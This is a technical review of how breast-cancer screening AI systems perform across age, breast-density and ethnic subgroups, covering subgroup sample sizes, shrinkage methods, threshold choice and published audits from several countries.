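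Neither Warren and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues corrected their subgroup results for multiple testing. This is defensible if readers treat the results as leads to follow up. In a safety audit, missing a real gap can deprive women of an early diagnosis, which is more serious than running an unnecessary follow-up study. A strict correction makes missed gaps more likely in the small groups where they are already common. A sensible compromise is to name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as women under 50 against older women, and reserve the full 5% significance level for them. The auditor can then report all other groups with their confidence intervals and check any worrying gap in new data.

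### Young women with dense breasts

Problems may be concentrated in women who belong to two groups at once, and these overlapping groups contain far fewer cancers. The Emory data had 182 cancers in women under 50 and 51 at density D. If the density D cancers had the same age distribution as the others, only 7 would be in women under 50. The real number is probably higher because dense breasts are more common in younger women, but even 20 cancers would leave an interval of ±19 points. Under the same assumption, combining densities C and D would give about 80 cancers in women under 50 and an interval of roughly ±10 points.

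Dividing cancers by more characteristics soon leaves very few in each subgroup. When Brown-Mulry and colleagues considered race, ethnicity, density, cancer subtype and four kinds of imaging finding together, their 1,368 cancers fell into 215 combinations, an average of about six each.

If a group is too small, even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the minimum size for tests of whether a group receives fewer favourable decisions than everyone else. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group that receives no favourable decisions needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant. They recommend the usual large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30. For smaller groups they recommend Bayesian intervals, which are more trustworthy but still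 wide.

Auditors often leave out small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* encourages researchers to check performance in key subgroups "especially when sample sizes are large enough". That is reasonable advice about where to draw conclusions, but an audit that reports only the large groups leaves out the women about whom least is known. It is better to report the small groups too, with their counts and wide intervals.

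### The bias in "largest minus smallest"

Audits that summarise many groups with one number usually report the highest sensitivity minus the lowest. On average, this difference is larger than the true gap, because chance tends to raise the highest measured sensitivity and lower the lowest.

Suppose four age bands have 50 cancers each and the true sensitivity is 73% in all of them. The difference between the highest and lowest observed sensitivity will average about 13 points. With ten such groups, it will average about 19 points. A system audited across ten such regions would therefore seem less fair by region than by age, even if it worked equally well in every group.

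Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary measures, including this one, by dividing 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups. All six exaggerated the differences between groups. For one of them, the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula, so an auditor can subtract it:

corrected variance = variance of the observed group results − average squared standard error

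If the answer is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

In the Emory results by race, sensitivity ranged from 60% in the category "other", which had only 10 cancers, to 80% in women of unknown race, who had only 25. Across all five race categories, the observed results have a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Chance alone would produce about 8.3, so the corrected variance is zero.

This does not show that the system is equally sensitive in every racial group. The calculation weights all five groups equally, so noise from the two smallest obscures the 6-point difference between Black women (653 cancers) and white women (619 cancers). Even a corrected summary cannot replace a comparison of the large groups.

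Intervals for these summaries need their own correction. Bootstrapping adds random variation to what is already in the data, so the exaggeration returns. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, Lum and colleagues found that none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. Their "double-corrected" estimator also subtracts the variation from bootstrapping, and its intervals contained the true value in 93% to almost 100% of simulations. When they applied it to a model that predicts income from US census data, gaps in sensitivity by age and race that had seemed clear were no longer distinguishable from zero.

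### Pooling sites

The most direct remedy is to include more cancers in the audit. The Emory hospitals took eight years to collect 182 cancers in women under 50, and at that pace they would need more than 14 years to reach 330. Two networks of that size could together reach 330 in a little over seven years. Kelly and colleagues pooled five English screening services with 349 to 455 cancers each.

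Pooling data from several sites can make an age gap appear where none exists. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% at one site and 60% at another, regardless of age. If the first site contributes 30% of the younger women's cancers and 70% of the older women's, the pooled sensitivities are 66% and 74%. An auditor can avoid this by comparing age groups within each site and then averaging the gaps.

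Site differences like these are realistic. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Sites also differ in thresholds and follow-up, and an auditor has to align the reference standard before combining their results.

### Adding cancer cases

An auditor can also take all the cancers from a large archive and only a sample of the cancer-free women. With 330 cancers and 1,000 cancer-free women under 50, the AI has to score 1,330 examinations instead of 65,000, and the interval for specificity is still only about ±1.4 points. Warren and colleagues recommend such enriched datasets for studying ethnicity, alongside representative ones. Enrichment reduces the number of images to score and label, but finding the 330 cancers still requires screening about 65,000 women.

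Enrichment makes positive predictive value meaningless for screening, but it does not distort sensitivity as long as the added cancers resemble those the programme normally sees. That condition is easy to break. The system's sensitivity was 86% in the validation study that Lunit submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, where about half the cases were cancers, but 73% in routine screening at the Emory hospitals. The studies differ in several ways, so the choice of cancers may not explain the whole gap.

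The safest approach is to draw cancers at random from a register within each age group and keep the natural mix of screen-detected, interval and next-round cancers. Kelly and colleagues took a similar approach when local databases were missing interval cancers, adding randomly chosen ones until each service matched the rate in national records.

### Paired comparisons

If the question is whether AI does better or worse than human readers, both can read the same mammograms. Cancers that both catch or both miss then add almost no noise, and the precision depends mainly on how often the two disagree. If b is the share of cancers that only the AI catches and c is the share that only the reader catches, the standard error of the difference is

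√[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of cancers an audit needs. In 723 cancers, Warren and colleagues found that sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with AI as the second reader than with two human readers, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2, or about ±2 points. Two separate groups of 723 women with cancer would have given about ±5 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would have taken seven times as many cancers. The width of the interval implies that the two arms reached different results for only about 7% of the cancers. Agreement was high partly because both arms used the same first reader and ended in human arbitration. Pairing helps less when an AI system on its own is compared with a reader, because the two disagree more often.

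Before the study, Warren and colleagues estimated by simulation that 200 cancers would give their non-inferiority test 80% power and that 275 would give it more than 90%. Those numbers apply to each centre as a whole, and a subgroup would need about as many for its own test.

Kelly and colleagues suggest 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, enough to keep the interval within ±5 points. This looks too low for a reliable test. If the AI and the reader were truly equal, an interval of exactly ±5 points would clear a 5-point margin only half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many cancers, or 300 to 400. They also say their figure corresponds to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their own data, finding 150 to 200 cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000.

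Pairing AI and reader results for the same women helps an auditor test whether the difference between AI and readers changes with age. But with two age groups of equal size, detecting such a change takes about four times as many cancers in total as detecting an overall difference of the same size. Pairing cannot remove the noise from a comparison of one age group with another, because no woman is in both groups.

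### Sharing information between groups

The remaining remedy is statistical. A raw estimate for women under 50 with density D ignores everything the audit has found out about other women under 50 and other women with density D. Regression and Bayesian models use that information by pulling the estimates for small groups towards a more general pattern. In a simple version known as empirical Bayes,

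adjusted estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities between groups, which the model estimates from the data. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and the average sensitivity is 73%. The raw sensitivity at density D in the Emory study was 62%, from 51 cancers, so w is about 0.4 and the adjusted estimate is 69%. With 1,000 cancers, w would be above 0.9 and the adjusted estimate would stay close to 62%.

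*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) develops a more flexible version. Its model has a term for each characteristic, such as an age band, and one for each combination of characteristics. A penalty shrinks terms that the data do not support. The model returns the raw estimates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same value if the penalty is very large. The method uses the data to choose the best penalty between these extremes.

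Herlihy and colleagues tested their method on hospital records of patients with diabetes. They treated the full set of 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew samples of 5,000 from it. Each sample had 32 groups by age, sex and race or ethnicity, and almost half had fewer than 25 patients. Their method and two simpler shrinkage methods were all far more accurate than raw estimates, especially in the small groups. Confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still reliable, equivalent to having about 56% more data. That gain is useful but too small to make up for having only 27 cancers in a group. For the false-negative rate (100% minus sensitivity), the intervals were still so wide that the researchers called the comparison inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equality.

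The same approach can test whether a combination of traits lowers sensitivity by more than their separate effects. An auditor could fit one model in which young age and dense breasts each lower sensitivity separately, and another that allows an extra loss when they occur together. If the second model fits clearly better, the AI's sensitivity in young women with dense breasts is lower than the separate effects would predict. With few cancers, though, this test will also miss real effects.

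*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several organisations that use the same AI model. Each shares only its group counts and average results, and the method uses these to improve everyone's estimates. In a test with US census data, it reduced the error in 48 of 50 states and territories, typically by half. Screening programmes that buy the same product could in principle do this without exchanging images, although the published tests used census, hospital and speech data, not mammograms.

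All of these methods make small groups look more like everyone else, so they are biased towards finding less disparity, as Khodak and colleagues warn. If the true sensitivity at density D is 62%, an adjusted figure of 69% hides more than half of the gap. An audit that uses such a model should report the raw estimates and the number of cancers beside the adjusted estimates, and a developer should not be free to choose between the raw and adjusted estimates after seeing both.

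Some groups will remain too small for any method. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers built a gap of 0.15 into their data. Their method detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. They recommend treating a group without a clear result as unresolved, and suggest collecting more data, combining groups or adopting safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance. In screening, one such safeguard could be keeping two human readers for women in an unresolved age group until the programme has recorded enough cancers to test the AI.

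## How performance changes with age

AI systems tend to flag a smaller share of healthy younger women than of healthy older women. They also seem to miss a larger share of cancers in younger women, although the evidence for this is weaker and one large American audit reported no significant age difference. Both patterns would appear if a system gave lower scores to younger women's mammograms, with or without cancer, because fewer of them would then reach the threshold for flagging.

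### False positives rise with age

*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested a system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration on tomosynthesis examinations from 4,855 women. None was diagnosed with cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) during two years of follow-up, so every flag was a false positive. The system gave each examination a case score for the likelihood that cancer was present and a risk score for the likelihood of cancer within the following year. The researchers applied the vendor's threshold to each score and used logistic regression to separate the effect of age from the effects of ethnicity and breast density.

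The results are odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of a false positive by another's. The odds are the probability of getting a false positive divided by the probability of not getting one. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the odds ratio for a false-positive case score was 0.6 at ages 41 to 50 (interval 0.5 to 0.7) and 1.9 at ages 71 to 80 (1.5 to 2.5). At these ratios, a system that flagged 7% of women aged 51 to 60 would flag about 4% of the younger group and 13% of the older one.

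The odds ratio for the risk score was 3.5 (2.4 to 5.1) at ages 61 to 70. This is less worrying because older women have a higher risk of cancer, and a high score is not necessarily wrong if the woman stays healthy for two years.

Barre, Ren and colleagues (2026) followed up with a study of 4,842 cancer-free women screened over the same years, *Breast area affects the performance of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm*. Older women still had higher case scores after adjustment for ethnicity, breast density and the area of the breast on the image. This suggests that density and breast size do not fully explain the age trend. However, the two studies share most of their authors and probably many of their patients, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

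Brown-Mulry and colleagues found independent support at the Emory hospitals, where they tested Lunit's tomosynthesis system at the threshold Lunit sets for commercial use. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | Cancer-free examinations | False-positive rate | Cancers | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 37,863 | 5% (5–5) | 182 | 71% (64–77) | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) |
| 50 to 75 | 109,628 | 7% (7–7) | 998 | 72% (69–75) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) |
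| 75 and over | 14,485 | 12% (11–12) | 188 | 81% (76–87) | 0.91 (0.89–0.94) |

The false-positive rates are close to the 4%, 7% and 13% in the calculation above, although the age bands differ.

The same trend appears in two-dimensional mammograms. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) analysed the top model from a 2022 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The competition's data consist of 54,706 screening images, and the results below are per image, not per woman.

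| Age | Images with cancer | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 90 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50 to 59 | 281 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 60 to 69 | 418 | 0.9% | 51% |
| 70 to 79 | 306 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 80 and over | 58 | 2.3% | 58% |

The rates are much lower than at Emory because the researchers chose a threshold that balanced sensitivity against positive predictive value, and it is hard to keep both high when only 2% of images show cancer. But the false-positive rate still almost quadruples between the youngest and oldest groups. Sensitivity shows no clear trend.

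Human readers tend to show the opposite pattern. At the British site that Payne and colleagues studied, readers had more false positives among women in their fifties than among those in their sixties. *Thirty years of population-based breast cancer screening in Iceland* reports higher recall rates and lower sensitivity at ages 40 to 49 than at 50 to 69. An AI system may therefore cause fewer unnecessary recalls among younger women than human readers do, which is a benefit as long as it does not miss more of their cancers.

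### Missed cancers

Brown-Mulry and colleagues state that performance at Emory did not differ significantly by age. That is true of the AUC, but it is hard to reconcile with their false-positive rates and sensitivities. The false-positive rates differed by far more than chance could explain. Sensitivity was 9 percentage points higher in women aged 75 and over than in those aged 50 to 75, with an interval of about 3 to 15 points when calculated from the rounded figures. This difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons between age bands. Only the two youngest groups had similar sensitivities.

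The difference between age groups is almost invisible in positive predictive value, which was 7% in the youngest group and 8% in the other two. Screening found cancer nearly three times as often in the oldest women as in the youngest, but the higher false-positive rate in older women cancelled out most of the increase in positive predictive value that their higher prevalence would have produced.

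Lunit helped fund the audit and employed three of its 13 authors, so the figures deserve more weight than the description of the system as robust across age groups. In 2026, Brown-Mulry, Isaac, Lee and other colleagues published a later version in *Nature Communications* that covers 167,860 examinations and again describes performance as robust across demographic groups. It includes about 4,400 more examinations than the earlier version but the same 1,368 cancers, so its sensitivity estimates are no more precise.

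The audit also left interval cancers out of its performance figures. Within 12 months of a negative screen, doctors diagnosed cancer in 28 women under 50 (13% of the cancers in that age group), 71 aged 50 to 75 (7%) and 6 aged 75 or over (3%). The system flagged 33 of these 105 cancers. If it flagged the same share at every age, including them would reduce sensitivity to about 66%, 69% and 79%, and the gap between the youngest and oldest women would grow from 10 points to 14. Longer follow-up would probably widen the gap further.

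A Korean team led by Ok Hee Woo studied which cancers another Lunit system missed among 1,097 invasive cancers diagnosed in 1,082 women between 2014 and 2020. The system missed 154 of them, or 14%, according to Hall (2025) in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*. The women whose cancers it missed were 49.7 years old on average, compared with 55.1 for those whose cancers it found. A cancer counted as missed unless the software marked its exact location, according to Yee in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*.

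The difference in average age allows only a rough estimate of sensitivity at each age. If ages in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, the system would have missed about 20% of cancers in women aged 45 and 8% in women aged 65. These miss rates would not carry over to a screening programme, because all the cancers were invasive, more than 40% were in the radiologists' most suspicious category before biopsy, and more than 70% of the women had dense breasts.

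The women whose cancers the AI missed were younger, and the missed cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade. Younger women usually have higher-grade tumours, so grade cannot explain the age difference. Dense tissue is a more likely reason. Three radiologists judged 95 of the missed cancers to be actionable, and reviewers attributed 56 of those misses to dense tissue. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* warns that relying on AI alone could overlook early cancers, especially in younger women and those with dense breasts. It also reports that radiologists had missed about a third of the same cancers.

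Some reports of no age gap come from studies too small to find one. Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, tested Transpara, a system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 202 women who later had a biopsy. They found no significant difference in sensitivity by age. But the women had only 39 malignant lesions, and the system missed two. Even if 13 of these lesions had been in younger women and both misses had been among them, the difference would still not have been significant (*p* of about 0.11).

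Two larger studies, which measured different things, are more reassuring about AI as part of a screening pathway. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the sensitivity of this combined reading was consistent across age groups. Radiologists may have caught cancers in younger women that the software alone would have missed. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with the first human reader in England and found that the AI's advantage in sensitivity was clearest in women over 65, though no age group stood out as a concern.

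### How one threshold can produce both gaps

An invented example shows how the same system can look better for younger women in one study and worse in another. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and it flags any score above 1.5. Younger women average 0 if they are healthy and 1.5 if they have cancer, while older women average 0.3 and 2.2.

Assuming scores are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average score for healthy younger women, so 7% of them get a false positive. It is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average for healthy older women, so 12% of them get one. Among women with cancer, the threshold is at the younger group's average, which gives a sensitivity of 50%. It is 0.7 standard deviations below the older group's average, which gives 76%.

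The same system can raise fewer false alarms in younger women and also miss more of their cancers. Nguyen and colleagues could see only the first pattern in their data because they studied healthy women, and Woo's team could see only the second because they studied women with cancer.

The table shows what happens when the clinic lowers the threshold for younger women. The last two columns are based on a hypothetical 10,000 women in each group, where 50 of the younger women and 100 of the older women have cancer.

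| Group | Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False positives | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.5 | 12% | 76% | 1,139 | 76 |
| Younger | 1.5 | 7% | 50% | 665 | 25 |
| Younger | 1.2 | 12% | 62% | 1,145 | 31 |
| Younger | 0.8 | 21% | 76% | 2,108 | 38 |

With a threshold of 1.2, younger women have the same false-positive rate as older women, but their sensitivity is still 14 percentage points lower. A lower threshold can compensate for younger women's lower scores overall, but not for the smaller difference between the average scores of those with and without cancer, which is 1.5 in the younger group and 1.9 in the older one. The AUC reflects this difference and would be about 0.86 for younger women and 0.91 for older women.

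The same reasoning applies to the Emory results. For women under 50, the false-positive rate was 5% and sensitivity was 71%. If scores were normally distributed, the average scores of healthy women and women with cancer would be about 2.2 standard deviations apart in this group, compared with about 2.1 in both older groups. The system therefore distinguished cancer from healthy tissue at least as well in the youngest women, and the gaps at Emory came from their lower scores overall. Lowering the threshold until the system flagged 7% of healthy women under 50 would raise sensitivity in that age group to about 76%, slightly above that for women aged 50 to 75. These estimates are approximate because real scores are not exactly normally distributed, but the AUCs predicted under this assumption are within 0.02 of the published ones.

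The Swedish VAI.B data are less encouraging. Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on 1,257 examinations from women with cancer aged 40 to 49, 1,677 from women with cancer aged 70 and over, and thousands from healthy women. All three systems performed significantly better in the older group (*p* < 0.001). The researchers measured performance by AUC, so changing the threshold would not remove this gap.

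The reference standard probably explains part of the disagreement. The main VAI.B analyses used three years of follow-up and included interval cancers, unlike the Emory audit. Adding the 105 interval cancers to the Emory calculation reduces the separation to about 2.0 in all three age groups and removes the youngest women's small advantage. Differences in imaging may also contribute. Tomosynthesis reduces the problem of overlapping tissue, which could help younger women most because more of them have dense breasts.

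### Setting the threshold on the wrong ages

A developer or clinic normally chooses a threshold from past examinations. If the women in those examinations differ in age from the women to be screened, the threshold will be wrong for the new group. Schurz and colleagues measured this error in three AI systems. They chose each system's threshold on one age group, so that the AI detected as many cancers as double reading by radiologists, and then applied it to women of all ages. The table gives the range of the error across the three systems, compared with a threshold chosen on the full age range.

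| Ages used to set the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| 50 to 69 | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
| 70 to 74 | −9% to −2% | −26% to −11% |

These are relative changes, so if a system flagged 7% of healthy women with the correct threshold, an increase of 130% would take it to 16% and an increase of 232% to 23%. The intervals for the 40–49 row are at most about 4 percentage points wide, so the differences between the three systems are not due to chance. A programme would have to check its own product instead of applying a standard correction for age.

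The invented example produces an effect of about the same size. Detecting 76% of cancers in younger women, the same sensitivity as in older women, requires a threshold of 0.8. That threshold would flag 92% of older women with cancer, but it would also raise the share of older women flagged without cancer from 12% to 31%. Younger women's cancers have low scores, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags many healthy older women.

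The error also occurs when healthy women and women with cancer come from different age groups, which can easily happen in a test set with added cancers. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers from women aged 55 or younger with healthy women over 55, the AUC fell for all three systems. Thresholds chosen on this mixture raised the false-positive rate by 95% to 160%. The opposite mixture, older women with cancer and younger healthy women, made two of the three systems look better than they were. In the invented example, that mixture gives an AUC of 0.94, higher than the true figure for either age group. A buyer therefore needs to know the ages of both the healthy women and the women with cancer to interpret a high AUC.

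The argument for using a separate threshold for each age group is that younger women otherwise get a less reliable clear result from the same test, but the results do not show that a programme should do this. As the threshold falls, each additional cancer found brings more false positives. In the example, lowering the younger women's threshold from 1.5 to 1.2 finds about 6 more cancers and adds 480 false positives, or roughly 80 per additional cancer. Lowering it from 1.2 to 0.8 adds nearly 140 false positives per additional cancer.

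A single threshold can be efficient even when it produces a large gap in sensitivity between age groups. At a threshold of 1.5, lowering it very slightly would add about 65 false positives per extra cancer found in younger women and about 62 in older women. A programme that aims to find as many cancers as possible for a fixed number of false positives would therefore keep the threshold close to 1.5 for both groups, despite a 26-point gap in sensitivity. Setting a lower threshold for younger women would make sensitivity more equal, but the programme would find fewer cancers than it could with the same number of false positives. This could still be reasonable, since a younger woman may lose more years of life to a missed cancer.

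Separate thresholds for each age group also have practical drawbacks. Setting a threshold reliably requires enough cancers from that age group, and younger groups have the fewest. Two women with identical scores could get different results because one had just turned 50.

Germany will face this choice when it starts inviting women aged 45 to 49, because Vara's thresholds come from a population screened from 50. If Vara's scores are also lower in younger women, the current thresholds would tag more than the intended 60% of them as normal and trigger fewer safety-net alerts. The programme could detect this by running the software silently on the first few thousand examinations. More than 99% of the women will not have cancer, so the share above each threshold would show within weeks whether healthy women's scores have shifted. Finding out how many cancers the software misses would take years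 of follow-up. Based on radiologist Derek Nguyen's study, RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* similarly advises hospitals to consider their own patient population before buying a system.

### Women under 40 and over 80

Kundu and colleagues also trained their own model on 217,672 two-dimensional images from the Emory hospitals, and its sensitivity fell with age, which appears to contradict the other results. Calculated from the accuracy, specificity and number of positive images they report, sensitivity was about 71% in women under 40, 70% at ages 40 to 49, 67% to 68% at ages 50 to 79, and 57% at 80 and over. In Brown-Mulry and colleagues' audit of the same hospitals, sensitivity was highest in the oldest women.

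The result for women under 40 probably reflects which of them had mammograms. Of the 3,326 images in this group, 936 (28%) were positive, compared with 4% at ages 40 to 49. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so ordinary screening could not produce this pattern. American women below the routine screening age usually have a mammogram because of a symptom or a high family risk. The data also include diagnostic images, which clinics take to investigate a suspicious finding. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the data contain too many high-risk younger patients and that this may exaggerate the model's performance.

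This kind of selection can raise sensitivity because a lump that a woman can feel is often larger and easier to see than a tumour found at screening. It also raises positive predictive value, which closely followed the share of positive images across the age groups (correlation 0.97). A model trained on such data might also learn to give higher scores to any breast that looks young. Consistent with this, the false-positive rate was highest in women under 40, although it was only 0.5%. But the AUC was lower in women under 40 than in those aged 70 to 79.

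The competition data contain only screening images and show no such excess. About 1% of the images from women under 40 were positive. The top model's sensitivity in this group was 90%, but that estimate is very unreliable because it is based on only five positive images.

The definition of a positive image is also a problem. American radiologists grade their findings on a scale called BI-RADS, where 4 means suspicious, 5 highly suspicious and 6 proven cancer. Kundu and colleagues counted all three grades as positive in the Emory data, and 85% of their positive images were grade 4. Many suspicious findings turn out to be harmless, especially in younger women. In the screening examinations that Brown-Mulry and colleagues analysed, biopsies confirmed cancer in 12% of the women under 50 who had them, compared with 49% of those aged 75 and over. The model's "sensitivity" in younger women therefore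 largely measures how often it flagged findings that radiologists had graded as suspicious but that were not cancer.

The drop in women over 80 is harder to dismiss because it was significant compared with women under 50, and sensitivity was only 51% among white women in the oldest group. Kundu and colleagues tried a separate threshold for women over 80, which raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.4. Across the 476 positive and 9,488 negative images from this age group, it would flag about 22 more positive images and produce about 39 more false positives. The loss of specificity was small, but sensitivity remained well below the overall average of 68%. Few screening programmes invite women of this age, so the result matters mainly for clinics that accept older patients on request or by referral.

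When sensitivity differs by age, a system's overall sensitivity can change as the ages of its patients change. Kundu and colleagues simulated this with 200 batches of 1,000 images, raising the share from women over 80 by 30 percentage points after the hundredth batch. They monitored sensitivity with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up how far each batch falls below the usual level, beyond a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. The alarm came two batches after the change, and there were four false alarms over the whole run. A real change would probably be much smaller, since less than 5% of the original images came from women over 80. The method also requires a correct label for every image, which a screening programme would have only after follow-up.

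## Breast density and ethnicity

Younger women tend to have denser breasts, so density may explain part of an age gap in AI performance. Density also varies between ethnic groups, so audits by age, density and ethnicity partly measure the same thing. In most of the larger density audits, AI systems had more trouble telling cancer from healthy tissue in the densest breasts, even where sensitivity was similar at every density. Results on ethnicity conflict, and some screening programmes have never collected the data needed to resolve the conflict.

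### How dense tissue hides a tumour

X-rays pass easily through fat, which appears dark on a mammogram. Glandular and fibrous tissue absorbs more and appears white. Tumours absorb about as much as this dense tissue, so they appear white too. A tumour surrounded by fat stands out, but the same tumour surrounded by dense tissue can be almost impossible to see, which radiologists call masking. Ordinary mammograms make masking worse by flattening the breast into one image, so that dense tissue above or below a tumour can cover it. Tomosynthesis reduces this overlap.

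*A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* reports a mammography sensitivity of 85.7% in the least dense breasts and 61.0% in the densest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) links dense breasts to later-stage disease at diagnosis.

An AI system works from the same image, so it cannot find a tumour that leaves no trace in it. It may still find indirect signs, such as specks of calcium, which are brighter than dense tissue, or a slight distortion of the tissue nearby. Dense tissue can also cause false positives, because overlapping strands of normal tissue can resemble a tumour. An audit by density therefore needs to report both missed cancers and false positives.

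### Norway: similar sensitivity, different cancers

Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran version 1.7 of Transpara on 99,489 examinations of 74,941 women in BreastScreen Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. In the table, a flag means a score of 10, which about a tenth of the examinations received. Separate software measured density and sorted the examinations into four grades roughly equivalent to A to D. The false-positive rates and the last column come from the published counts.

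| Density | Examinations | False-positive rate | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Interval cancers flagged | All cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,178 | 7.0% | 68 of 81 (84%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 79% |
| B | 49,345 | 10.3% | 328 of 369 (89%) | 30 of 81 (37%) | 80% |
| C | 23,919 | 10.5% | 185 of 200 (93%) | 42 of 80 (53%) | 81% |
| D | 6,047 | 12.8% | 36 of 38 (95%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 76% |

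Bergan and colleagues' conclusion that the system performed well at all densities, and especially in extremely dense breasts, holds for screen-detected cancers. But the system's sensitivity for all cancers combined varied little with density and was lowest at density D, even though it flagged a larger share of both screen-detected and interval cancers there than at density A. This is because interval cancers, which the system usually missed, made up 10% of cancers at density A and 40% at density D.

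The system also flagged almost twice as many healthy women at density D as at density A, which helped keep its sensitivity up. If scores were normally distributed, the average scores of healthy women and women with cancer would be about 2.3 standard deviations apart at density A and 1.9 at density D. Raising the threshold at density D until the system flagged only 7% of healthy women there would reduce sensitivity to about 65%. This estimate is rough because only 63 women at density D had cancer.

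Masking is much clearer in the radiologists' results. They found 90% of the cancers at density A and 60% at density D.

The share of cancers the system flagged varied about as much by hospital as by breast density. It flagged 95% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger and 86% in Bergen, although both centres used X-ray machines from the same manufacturer.

These results also come from old software. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations from two other Norwegian centres. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%, because 23 of the 200 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it.

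An update like this could widen the density gap. If it halved the misses among screen-detected cancers at every density and changed nothing else, sensitivity in the table above would rise from 79% to 86% at density A but only from 76% to 78% at density D, where more of the cancers are interval cancers.

### Korea, the Emory hospitals and Sweden

Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, studied a younger population with much denser breasts. They ran Lunit's software for two-dimensional mammograms on the first screening examinations of 89,855 Korean women, whose average age was 43.5. Radiologists graded the breasts of 87% of the women as dense, and only 143 women were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. The table shows their results beside Brown-Mulry and colleagues' tomosynthesis results from Emory, with 95% confidence intervals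 in brackets.

| Population | Density | Cancers | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | A and B | 18 | 78% (52–94) | 3.9% | 0.87 |
| Korea | C | 66 | 64% (51–75) | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Korea | D | 59 | 68% (54–79) | 8.5% | 0.80 |
| Emory | A | 100 | 73% (64–82) | 5% | 0.95 |
| Emory | B | 633 | 77% (74–80) | 8% | 0.92 |
| Emory | C | 568 | 71% (67–74) | 7% | 0.90 |
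| Emory | D | 51 | 62% (49–76) | 7% | 0.87 |

In the Korean cohort, the false-positive rate more than doubled between non-dense and extremely dense (density D) breasts. The cohort included almost 90,000 healthy women, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. Sensitivity was 10 percentage points lower in extremely dense breasts than in non-dense ones, but the interval runs from 13 points higher to 33 points lower. There were only 143 cancers, too few to show how sensitivity changes with density.

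The Korean result also depends on whether radiologists or software grade the density. Radiologists placed 37,349 women in density D, while Lunit's software placed only 16,636. With the software's grades, sensitivity was 75% in both density D and non-dense breasts, so the gap disappears.

Kwon and colleagues, who included Lunit employees, excluded women who had an ultrasound at the same visit, which may have removed many women with dense breasts. They also excluded women diagnosed more than a year after the mammogram, so a masked tumour found in the thirteenth month does not count as a miss.

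The Emory audit had many more cancers. Sensitivity was 6 points lower at density C than at density B, with an uncertainty interval of about 1 to 11 points, calculated from the rounded figures. The true gap is probably wider because these figures leave out interval cancers, 71 at density C and 26 at density B. If the system flagged 31% of interval cancers at each density, as it did overall, including them would give sensitivities of about 75% at density B, 67% at C and 58% at D.

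Sweden's VAI.B data provide the strongest evidence of a density gap, because the main analyses used three years of follow-up and included interval cancers. Schurz and colleagues found that all three AI systems they tested had the highest AUC at density A and the lowest at density D (*p* < 0.001). This shared pattern suggests that the images are at least partly responsible for the gap.

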